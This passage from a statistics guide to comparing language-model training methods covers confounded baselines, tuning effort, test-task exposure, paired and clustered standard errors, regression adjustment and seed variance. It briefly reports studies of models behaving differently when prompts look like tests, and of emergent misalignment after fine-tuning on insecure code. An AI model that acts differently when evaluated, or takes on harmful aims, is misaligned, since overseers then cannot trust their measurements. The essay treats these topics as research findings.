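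The repair reversed the ranking. On six mathematics tests, the corrected two-stage pipeline averaged 57.0, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best of five mixed methods. The 53.2 comes from the SRFT paper, so differences in test settings may account for part of the gap. The team also rebuilt two of the mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, in their own set-up, where they scored 46.3 and 48.8. LUFFY's developers had reported 50.1 for their method. The team ran each rebuilt method only once, but both trailed the pipeline by 8 to 11 points, far more than the pipeline's own scores varied between runs. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT's reported average of 62.5 is still higher than the pipeline's 59.9.

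The arms also differed in how much computation they used. By the team's counting method, the full pipeline needs roughly 14 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, about twice as many as LUFFY, so they tested a short version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500. It used 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT, and still averaged 55.6.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the pipeline scored 43.7 on five tests and the best mixed method, HPT, scored 21.5. This 22.2-point gap doesn't show how much damage the faults did, because the team reports no Llama baseline trained with the faulty code. HPT's score also comes from its own paper, which used a different prompt. The two methods that the team rebuilt scored 14.4 and 15.6, so the pipeline's lead on Llama doesn't depend on scores taken from other papers.

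It is not entirely certain who used the faulty code, because ReLIFT's developers have not released their exact configuration and HPT gives few details of its supervised training. No one in this dispute has tested a mixed method that starts from a properly fine-tuned model, which might beat both. A developer can guard against such faults by training the baseline in the same package as the new method and checking one baseline run against a second package.

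### Unequal tuning effort

A low learning rate, which makes each update move the weights less, also weakened SRFT's supervised baseline. SRFT's developers used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate that LUFFY's and ReLIFT's developers used. When Limozin and colleagues trained a baseline with SRFT's settings in working code, it averaged 48.3 on the six tests in the table. With the LUFFY settings, it averaged 53.8. SRFT itself had scored 55.9, so its lead over supervised fine-tuning shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

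The batch size and learning-rate decay schedule also changed between the two baselines, so the 5.5-point difference reflects all the changes together. The comparison is still uneven, and may now favour the baseline, because nobody retrained SRFT to see whether better settings would help it too.

Tuning effort is a confounder whenever developers try many settings for their own method and take the baseline's from an earlier paper. Giving both methods the same learning rate would not solve this, since a rate that suits one can ruin the other. An equal tuning budget is better. As with test settings, each method gets the same number of tries, n, and the researcher tunes on separate questions. She also searches an equally wide range for each method and retrains the winning version with new seeds. The estimand is then

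(expected score of method A after n tries) − (expected score of method B after n tries).

Which method scores higher can depend on n, the number of tries each gets, because a longer search can find better settings as well as scores that are high by luck. A method that works only within a narrow range of learning rates may score lower than its rival when each gets three tries and higher when each gets thirty, so papers should report n. Researchers must also decide whether to give each method equal tries or equal computation. One LUFFY run takes about as much computation as 2.7 supervised runs, so equal computation would allow the supervised baseline more tries.

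### Earlier exposure to the test task

Two arms may also start from different base models, as when someone compares models from different companies. Some base models have been trained far more than others on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination, in which the test questions themselves leak into the training data. For example, a developer who adds question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data trains the model on the task even if none of those exercises appears in the test.

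Researchers examined 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. In a regression that controlled for pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps fell to about half a point. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) calls this remedy train-before-test.

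Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately created the advantage by fine-tuning a set of older models on the task data. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, but each gap shrank to 0.6 points when the researchers trained both groups on the task. In the second, they changed the format of two tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer and older models did about equally well when the score depended on which answer text the model assigned the highest probability, but the newer ones led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the model had to choose a letter from a list. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions, and memorised test items would not explain why they led only in that format.

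Unequal tuning could have produced the same result if the fine-tuning settings happened to suit the older models. To check this, the team deliberately favoured the newer models, choosing the best of five learning rates for each and leaving the older ones at the default. The estimated gap on MMLU moved by only one point, from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones.

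Although the paper's title calls exposure a confounder, its causal graph shows a mediator, with release date affecting exposure and exposure affecting the score. Whether to control for exposure therefore depends on the question. Someone who will use a model without further training needs the total effect of choosing the newer one, including any benefit from practice. Finding out whether pretraining has improved in other ways requires the direct effect, which train-before-test estimates by setting exposure to the same high level for every model. This works only if practice eventually stops helping, since otherwise models with more earlier exposure would keep their advantage. The paper's estimate of the direct effect is −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, but the GSM8K figure has a standard error of 3.2 points, so an improvement of several points there remains possible.

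The remedy worked less well on tests that were less like the training data. MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, while most of the practice questions had four, and the gap on MMLU-Pro fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. On a version of MMLU-Pro that the team cut to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 61 models and 24 tests, trying the same three learning rates for every model on every test. They measured how far the tests agreed in ranking the models with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The method raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two tests put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the rankings are right, because the fine-tuning could have imposed a common order. But ranking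 the base models by how well they predicted new text before any fine-tuning gave largely the same order as ranking them afterwards on the tests, with an average τ of 0.78. However, the team had dropped six candidate tests for anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than 20% of models failing to improve. Because that choice depended on the result of the intervention, it may make the method look better than it is.

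*Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) gives another reason to adopt the procedure. It models benchmarking as a game in which developers decide how much to train for the test. An equilibrium is a state in which no developer gains by changing plans, and under current practice the game has none. If every model gets the same task training before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality.

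### The choice of training set

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, object that the result depends on which data the models are trained on. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Many tests have no training set, so researchers have to choose the training data themselves. However, the experiment measured how much one model's score varies, not whether the gap between two models does, and 1,000 examples may be too few for further training to stop improving accuracy.

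Their alternative first trains the model with reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. The model then trains on the test questions without their answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and the training rewards those that give the most common answer. Changing the first question moved accuracy by less than 1%. Because training on test questions could seem like cheating, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, where the models scored almost as well.

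In the original papers, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points above the base model. The gap nearly vanished after every model went through the procedure, though some of it may have disappeared because the test settings differed from those in the papers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent lead.

Most of the other fine-tuned models had received reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the procedure gives the base model some too, so the control arm receives a version of the treatment. The small remaining gap therefore estimates what a training recipe adds beyond brief practice without an answer key. That estimate is useful to someone who claims to have taught a model new reasoning, but it isn't the total effect of the recipe on the model's score. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the other fine-tuning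 did nothing.

### When the base model changes the size of the effect

Exposure cannot confound a comparison between a base model and its own fine-tuned version, because both had the same exposure before fine-tuning. The same is true of the 400-prompt steering experiment, in which both arms use the same weights. Exposure can still be an effect modifier, so the same intervention may have a large effect on one base model and none on another.

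Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, studied this with two base models and several kinds of task. They measured how well a model already fits a task by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n sampled answers to a question are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model with 2 correct answers out of 16 has an accuracy of 12.5%, but its pass@8 is 77%.

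The table gives the original score and the points gained from three kinds of reinforcement learning. The second kind uses a single training problem, and the third rewards the most common answer to each test question. Operation contains problems with newly invented arithmetic symbols, and SynLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Base model and task | Fit | Original score | Full data, correct rewards | One problem | Most common answer |
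|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8 | +30.2 | +24.4 | +21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Strong | 27.2 | +55.2 | +42.0 | +28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5 | +41.1 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5 | +6.1 | −2.2 | +8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | Strong | 60.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 | +23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8 | +20.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

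Training on the full data helped everywhere. Training on one problem helped only where the fit was already strong, and the most-common-answer method did nothing for the logic puzzles. Llama's 8.7-point gain on MATH-500 is an exception to the pattern. Wang and Heckel's two-stage remedy combines one-problem training with the most-common-answer method, so it might leave both base models near zero on puzzles like SynLogic, although Qwen can reach 42.6 with ordinary training. In one of their own tests, on medical diagnosis, using the second stage without the first produced a model that diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

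Leaked test questions do not explain the whole pattern. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly in 21.2% of cases. It never did so for Operation, yet minimal training worked at least as well there. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the fit between model and task predicts these gains better than contamination does. Leaks may still contribute to the gains in mathematics.

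The same variable can be a confounder in one comparison and an effect modifier in another. On MATH-500, training on one problem does worse than training on the full data within each base model, by 5.8 points for Qwen and 8.3 for Llama. But Qwen trained on one problem scores 65.2 and Llama trained on the full data scores 38.6, so comparing only those two scores would make training on one problem look 26.6 points better. The base model confounds this comparison because it differs between the arms and affects the score.

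Comparing runs that share a base model removes this confounding, but the effect can still differ between base models. Training on one problem raises Qwen's score by 24.4 points and lowers Llama's by 2.2. The average, a gain of 11.1 points, describes neither model. Researchers should therefore report the effect for each base model and say which models any average covers.

An effect modifier is not necessarily the reason an effect varies. The two base models differ in developer, pretraining data and instruction tuning as well as in fit, and the tasks differ in more than difficulty. To test whether fit itself matters, a researcher could take two copies of one base model, give one of them extra pretraining on logic puzzles, and then train both on the same single problem.

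## Comparing arms on the same prompts

Even when both arms share a base model, training code and test settings, the prompts vary greatly in difficulty. As in the 400-prompt steering experiment, this causes no bias if every prompt runs in both arms. Suppose prompt i has difficulty d_i, which lowers the score equally in both arms, and the intervention has an effect τ_i on it. Then

Y_i(0) = a − d_i + noise

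Y_i(1) = a − d_i + τ_i + noise,

and subtracting the first line from the second removes d_i. The average of these differences also equals the difference between the two arms' averages, so pairing by prompt leaves the estimate unchanged. What it changes is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically stray from the true value if someone repeated the experiment.

When arms see different prompts, differences between the prompts can affect the comparison. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that compares a model's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems with its accuracy on 5,000 variants with new names and numbers. Accuracy changed significantly in eight of the 20 models tested. But the variants tended to contain larger numbers, and in four of those eight models the change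 was no longer significant after adjusting for number size.

### The paired standard error

Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the scores in the two arms across n prompts, and let ρ be the correlation between the arms' scores on the same prompt. The variance of a difference is

Var(Y(1) − Y(0)) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀.

Each arm's own standard error is SE = σ/√n, so dividing by n and taking the square root gives

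SE_paired = √(SE₁² + SE₀² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₀).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula whenever two models answer the same questions. The unpaired formula leaves out the last term, so it overstates the uncertainty if the arms tend to do badly on the same prompts.

Suppose two arms answer the same 400 prompts, each answer is scored right or wrong, and both arms have accuracy near 50%. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so each arm's accuracy has a standard error of 0.5/√400 = 0.025. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.025²), or about 0.035. With pairing, if the two arms' scores have a correlation ρ of 0.6, it is √(0.8 × 0.025²), or about 0.022. An unpaired analysis would need 1,000 prompts per arm, or 2.5 times as many, for the same precision. When the two arms' scores have equal variance, this multiplier is 1/(1 − ρ).

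These invented counts have almost exactly that correlation:

| | Trained model right | Trained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 160 | 30 |
| Original model wrong | 50 | 160 |

Accuracy rises from 190 to 210 correct out of 400 prompts, a gain of 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) is −1.9 to 11.9 points for the unpaired analysis and 0.6 to 9.4 for the paired one, so only the paired interval excludes zero. The arms agree on 320 prompts, so the evidence for a gain comes from the other 80, of which 50 improved and 30 got worse.

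A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Pairing helped less in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), which compared six models that got 24% to 29% of 1,497 questions right. It reduced a typical standard error from about 0.016 to 0.013, and five of the 15 comparisons were significant with or without it. Using the same random draws in both arms can raise the correlation. If the correlation is negative, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to report.

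### Paraphrases and shared passages

The formula treats each prompt as independent evidence. Many test sets break this assumption because they contain groups of related prompts, or clusters, such as several questions about one passage or several wordings of one question. MGSM, for example, has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that allowing for the clusters raised the standard error of a model's score on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

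Those figures are for one model's score. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the *differences* in the arms' scores within a cluster. A question that is hard in all ten wordings lowers both arms' scores, so its difficulty cancels. The differences are correlated when the intervention helps with some questions and hurts with others, because scores on all the paraphrases of a question then tend to change in the same direction.

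Suppose that the 400 prompts are 40 questions with ten paraphrases each, and that the differences for two paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of r = 0.5. With m paraphrases per question, each difference varies along with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (m − 1)r = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

The standard error grows by √5.5, or about 2.3, from 0.022 to 0.052. The 5-point gain then has an interval from about −5 to 15 points, and the 400 prompts give only as much precision as about 73 independent ones. Writing more paraphrases would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error to 0.050. Using 80 questions with five paraphrases each would reduce it to 0.039 with the same number of prompts.

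Ignoring clusters can turn noise into a finding. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, asked models to state their confidence after each step of a mathematical solution. In one test, Theron compared the drop in confidence at a model's first error with the drop at the same step of correct solutions to the same problem. For the model Qwen2.5-7B the average gap was 0.36 points. Treating 379 solutions as independent gave a p-value of 0.0118, while averaging within each problem first gave 0.0591. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally call values below 0.05 significant.)

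Researchers can plan for clusters before collecting data. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to test for changes after fine-tuning, and calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. It was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Kaplan estimated that detecting a 5-point change in those models would take 50 to 140 questions. In the running example, the smallest detectable change is about 6 points with 400 unrelated prompts and about 15 points with 40 questions in ten wordings.

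### Three ways to allow for clusters

A **clustered standard error** keeps the simple average difference and changes only the estimate of its uncertainty. For each cluster, the researcher adds up how far its differences lie from the overall average. She then squares these sums, adds them and takes the root:

SE_clustered = (1/n) √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (D_ic − D̄) ]² ),

where D_ic is the difference on prompt i in cluster c and D̄ is the average of all n differences. If the differences in a cluster lean the same way, their sum is large. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel. The formula allows any pattern of correlation inside a cluster, but it requires the clusters to be independent of each other and reasonably numerous. A bootstrap that resamples whole clusters with replacement rests on the same idea. Kaplan used one, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes one.

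With few clusters, the clustered standard error is unreliable and tends to be too small. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. It had 20 items, so it relied mainly on a paired test that used one value per item. A logistic regression with clustered standard errors gave the same direction for every main result. One result about refusals had a p-value of 0.050 in that regression, which is weak evidence when the standard error may be too small.

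A **mixed-effects model** describes the scores directly. It gives each question its own random level, usually drawn from a normal distribution, and estimates how much the levels vary. The simplest version also assumes that any two prompts in a cluster are equally correlated. The model can handle many arms and clusters of unequal size in one analysis, but leaving out a term can inflate the standard error. Mandujano Reyes first included a random level for each of the 14 subjects in the test but none for each question. The standard error of a difference between models was 0.0157, which meant losing nearly all the benefit of pairing. Adding the question level reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a simple paired test.

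Even in the improved version, the gap between two models is the same in every subject. Subtracting one arm from the other cancels the random levels, which leaves no source of correlation between the differences. For the 40 questions with ten paraphrases each, this kind of statistical model would give a standard error of about 0.022 instead of 0.052. To avoid this, the researcher has to add a term that lets the intervention's effect vary by question.

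Długosz and colleagues also used a statistical model with only a random intercept for each question, but they calculated their intervals by refitting it to 2,000 resamples of whole questions, each with all its variants, which captures variation in the effect across questions. With a single fit and the standard formula, two more language models had significant effects, but one of those fits had failed. The results for the other 12 language models don't show that their accuracy was unchanged, because 100 original questions are too few to rule out a modest drop.

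**Generalized estimating equations** model the average score at each setting of the intervention. The researcher guesses the correlation within clusters, which affects precision, and then computes clustered standard errors that remain valid if the guess is wrong. Theron used this method in an experiment that inserted a confidence rating into a model's unfinished solution just after an error. Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 20.8% of cases when the rating was 10%, compared with 10.6% when it was 95%. The estimated effect was 0.79 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.19. Each unfinished solution had eight continuations per condition, so treating them as independent would have exaggerated the evidence.

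For right-or-wrong scores, logistic mixed-effects models and estimating equations can give different answers that are both correct. Suppose an intervention raises accuracy from 10% to 25% on hard questions and from 75% to 90% on easy ones. The odds of a right answer triple on each kind of question. If half the questions are hard, overall accuracy rises from 42.5% to 57.5%, and the overall odds rise by a factor of only 1.83. A logistic mixed-effects model estimates the factor of 3, and estimating equations estimate the factor of 1.83. Reporting the gain in percentage points avoids the confusion, because the gain is 15 points on each kind of question and overall.

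| Method | Effect it estimates | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error on the differences | Average difference across prompts | Independent clusters, and enough of them |
| Mixed-effects model | Effect for a given question | Correct random terms, including one for varying effects; usually normal distributions |
| Generalized estimating equations | Effect on the average over all questions | A correct formula for the average; independent clusters, and enough of them |

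The clustered standard error is the best default for comparing two arms when there are at least a few dozen clusters, because it requires the fewest assumptions and anyone can check it from the table of differences.

### Adjusting for the original model's earlier score

Sometimes a prompt can run in only one arm. In a live trial, a company might assign each conversation at random to the original or the steered model, because the user's later messages depend on the earlier answers. Random assignment prevents bias, but one arm may get more of the hard prompts by chance. A covariate, meaning a variable recorded before the intervention, can correct for this. A good choice is the original model's score on the same opening prompt in an earlier run. The usual method is to fit the regression

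Y = α + τX + βZ + error,

where X is 1 for steered conversations and 0 for the others, and Z is the earlier score.

Freedman objected in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* (2008) that random assignment does not justify this equation. The equation assumes that the intervention has the same effect on every subject and that scores rise linearly with Z. If either assumption fails, the estimate is slightly biased in small samples, the usual standard error can be too large or too small, and adjusting can make the estimate less precise than a plain difference in averages. The last two problems remain however large the sample is.

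Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, showed that a small change deals with most of this. The researcher adds an interaction, which lets the slope differ between arms:

Y = α + τX + βZ + γX(Z − Z̄) + error.

This is the same as fitting a separate line in each arm, using each line to predict the average score over all the prompts, and subtracting. In large samples it is never less precise than making no adjustment, even if the true relation is curved. The ordinary regression goes wrong because the larger arm dominates the shared slope, while the smaller arm needs the bigger correction. Lin simulated 40,000 experiments with 1,000 subjects each, in a case chosen to be hard on regression, and measured how much the estimates varied:

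| Share of subjects in arm A | No adjustment | Ordinary regression | With interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.093 | 0.171 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.099 |

With two arms of equal size, the ordinary regression does as well as the version with the interaction. With three or more arms, such as several doses of a steering vector, it can make the estimates less precise even if the arms are equal, so each arm should have its own regression line. Lin also recommends a "sandwich" standard error, which does not require the regression model to be correct. For right-or-wrong scores, linear regression is safer than logistic regression, because the logistic estimate can stay wrong however much data the researcher collects, as Freedman showed in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* (2008). *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*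 (2024) places Lin's method in a wider family that can also use non-linear predictions.

Lin's reply settles the statistical dispute for large samples, but Freedman's advice to publish the unadjusted averages first still holds. Researchers who try many sets of covariates can pick the one that gives the answer they like best.

Where possible, pairing works better than adjustment. Suppose a researcher can collect only 400 answers and accuracy is near 50%. Splitting 400 prompts evenly between two arms gives a standard error of 0.050 for the difference in accuracy. Adjusting for a covariate that has a correlation of 0.6 with the score reduces this to 0.040, because adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − 0.6². Running the same 200 prompts in both arms, with a correlation of 0.6 between their scores, gives 0.032.

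Adjusting for Z usually adds nothing when every prompt has run in both arms. Z then has the same average in each arm, so the regression returns exactly the average paired difference. Its standard error may be smaller if Z predicts which prompts respond most to the intervention. But Lin notes that this standard error ignores how the average of Z varies by chance between samples of prompts, so it is too small for a claim about a wider population.

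The exception is when the researcher knows the make-up of that population. In the invented steering experiment, the effect was −20 points on matters of taste and −4 on factual claims. If a random sample contained 220 taste prompts and 180 factual ones, the paired average would be −12.8. If the researcher knew that users send equal numbers of each, she could weight the two groups equally and recover the population average of −12.

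### A fixed list or a sample of prompts

Whether the differences between prompts count as noise depends on the claim. Let Var(τ_i) be the variance of the true effect across prompts, and let V be the average variance of a difference when the same prompt is run again. For independent prompts,

SE² = (Var(τ_i) + V) / n if the prompts are a sample,

SE² = V / n if they are the whole list of interest.

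Wang calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. Rerunning the prompts reveals only the prediction noise, so a result can be stable across runs and still depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

Whether a claim covers only the tested questions or also others like them matters most when prompts are clustered. In the example with 40 questions, each difference has a variance of about 0.2, and paraphrases of the same question share half of it. If the model's random choices are independent, the shared half comes from real variation in the effect between questions. It is not noise for a claim about those 40 questions alone, so the standard error is √(0.1/400), or about 0.016, and the interval for the 5-point gain runs from about 2 to 8 points. For a claim about questions of this kind, the standard error is 0.052 and the interval runs from −5 to 15 points. The data therefore show that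 training raised accuracy on these questions, but not that it would do so on others like them.

The data cannot show which interval to report. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of 100 clusters in which a treatment had an effect of +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the rest. They sampled individuals from all 100 clusters and assigned the treatment at random. The ordinary standard error was 0.007 and the clustered one 0.051. They write that both are correct, "but for different estimands". The smaller figure was right for this population because the sample included every cluster in it. The larger figure would have been right if the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, although the data would have looked the same.

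A fixed list is appropriate when the prompts themselves matter, as in Wang's examples of a driving test with published questions and a set of famous unsolved problems. A company's list of requests that its assistant must always refuse is similar. For most other tests, readers want to know about an ability or a habit, so the prompts should count as a sample.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in which experimenters test people on a few words and draw conclusions about the whole language, as though the sample were the whole population. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies his argument to claims about GPT-4's abilities. It describes two experimenters who each pick some nouns and verbs at random. One concludes that people handle nouns better and the other that they handle verbs better, because neither accounted for how the choice of words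 affected the results.

Miller's analysis assumes that the questions come from an infinite, unseen "super-population", but benchmark authors usually write or collect whatever questions they can instead of sampling at random. The standard error then covers only other prompts that the same process might have produced, not prompts from a different source. A company can do better by drawing prompts at random from its own logs. It should then treat each user as a cluster, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. Prompts that a researcher kept because the original model failed on them are not a random sample of its users' requests, and a larger standard error won't correct for that selection.

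## Random seeds in training and in sampling

A standard error calculated from prompts treats the models as fixed, but fine-tuning is itself partly random. The training seed usually sets the starting values of the new weights and the order of the training examples, so a second run with another seed produces a different model. Let Y₀ be the original model's average score and Y(s) the score of the model fine-tuned with seed s. Two claims that sound alike then concern different quantities:

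this fine-tuned model differs from the original: Y(s) − Y₀

this training method changes models: E_s[Y(s)] − Y₀,

where E_s is the average over training seeds. A company deciding whether to release a model it has already trained needs only Y(s) − Y₀, and it can measure that precisely by using enough prompts. A paper that recommends a training method makes a claim about the average over seeds, and one training run gives it a sample of one.

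The training seed can affect whether a study finds emergent misalignment, in which models express harmful aims on unrelated subjects after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, using two training seeds, and scored the results for alignment from 0 to 10. The insecure version scored significantly worse under both seeds in two models, and under only one seed in three others. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was 0.99 points with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 with the other (p < 0.001), so a study with a single seed could have reported either result. Even two seeds are too few to estimate how often the training would make such a model misaligned.

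Averaging over fine-tuning runs from one base model doesn't capture the variation due to pretraining. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained with a different seed and then fine-tuned with five more seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance in scores on two tasks and 13% on a third. Researchers who fine-tune one downloaded model can't measure this variance, so their claim covers only fine-tuning runs that start from that model. In the 400-prompt steering experiment, both arms use the same weights, so the training seed matters only for a claim about other models trained with the same recipe.

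### Four sources of variation

Suppose a researcher trains S models with one method, gives each the same I prompts and collects R answers per prompt. The score of run s on prompt i in answer r is

Y_sir = μ + a_s + b_i + c_si + e_sir,

and the variance of the arm's average score is

σ²_run/S + σ²_prompt/I + σ²_run×prompt/(S·I) + σ²_sampling/(S·I·R).

| Source | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
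| Training run (a) | Some runs turn out better overall | More runs |
| Prompt (b) | Some prompts are harder for every run | More prompts |
| Run × prompt (c) | A run does better on particular prompts than other runs do | More runs or more prompts |
| Sampling (e) | The same model answers the same prompt differently | More answers, prompts or runs |

When both arms use the same prompts, the prompt term reflects only how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt. That variation matters only for claims about prompts that weren't tested.

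Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these parts for two kinds of small game-playing network, one with memory and one without. The study used 30 training seeds for each kind and 64 game maps in place of prompts. With one evaluation per run, evaluation noise made up 25% of the variance between seeds in the gap in final success. Detecting a 10-point gap would take 11 pairs of runs, and evaluating each run three times would only reduce that to 9. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had learned the task, evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance, and three evaluations per run cut the required number of pairs from 93 to 46. A short pilot that evaluates each trained model more than once can therefore show whether to put the remaining effort into training or evaluation.

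More runs can't make up for too few prompts. Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 pairs to estimate the gap to within 5 points on the 64 maps in the test, and 178 to estimate it that precisely for new maps.

### An example with three runs per arm

A researcher compares two training methods, with three runs of each. Suppose that true scores vary between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that evaluation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points to each run's score. The variance of one measured score is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, so the standard error of the difference between the methods is

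√(4.25/3 + 4.25/3) ≈ 1.7 points.

If the researcher ignores the variation between runs, she gets a standard error of √(0.25/3 + 0.25/3) ≈ 0.4 points. With an observed gain of 2 points, this gives a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correct interval, which includes the variation between runs, is about −2.7 to 6.7 points. It is wide partly because six runs give only a rough estimate of that variation, so the interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

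Using four times as many prompts would halve the evaluation noise but reduce the standard error only from 1.68 to 1.65. Twelve runs per arm would reduce it to 0.84. If one arm is the untrained original model, only the other arm has training variation. The standard error is then about 1.2 with three training runs and three evaluations of the original.

The standard deviation of the measured scores within an arm already includes the variation from both training and sampling, so a researcher can treat each run's average score as one observation without measuring the two separately. Resampling only the test items misses the variation between runs. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with large differences between runs, 95% intervals calculated that way contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, and adding runs did not help.

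### Results that changed with a new seed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training data and recipes, they trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimated the uncertainty from testing on 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points and the variation between runs at roughly twice that. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. They kept one accuracy effect, a 6.9-point difference between recipes, because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

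If the standard deviation between runs is 4.4 points, a 90% chance of detecting the study's largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per arm. An effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These run counts are rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only three runs, which are compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

The low score also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs. The model from that run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Other outcomes varied little, with all three models reasoning in Greek and typical reasoning lengths between 132 and 152 words. The number of runs a study needs therefore depends on the outcome being measured as well as the training method.

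Even a smaller spread between runs can produce a false finding when the effect is also small. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026) describes an entry to a competition in which models had to pick the one true statement about an image from three. With the original seed, 42, errors fell as the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Hoque and Hossain then retrained with three new seeds, keeping the same examples at each size. The table gives the error rate in percent on 1,000 test items.

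| Training examples | Seed 42 | Seed 13 | Seed 73 | Seed 101 | Average of the new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.97 |
| 2,348 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.03 |
| 2,600 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.07 |
| 3,000 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.07 |

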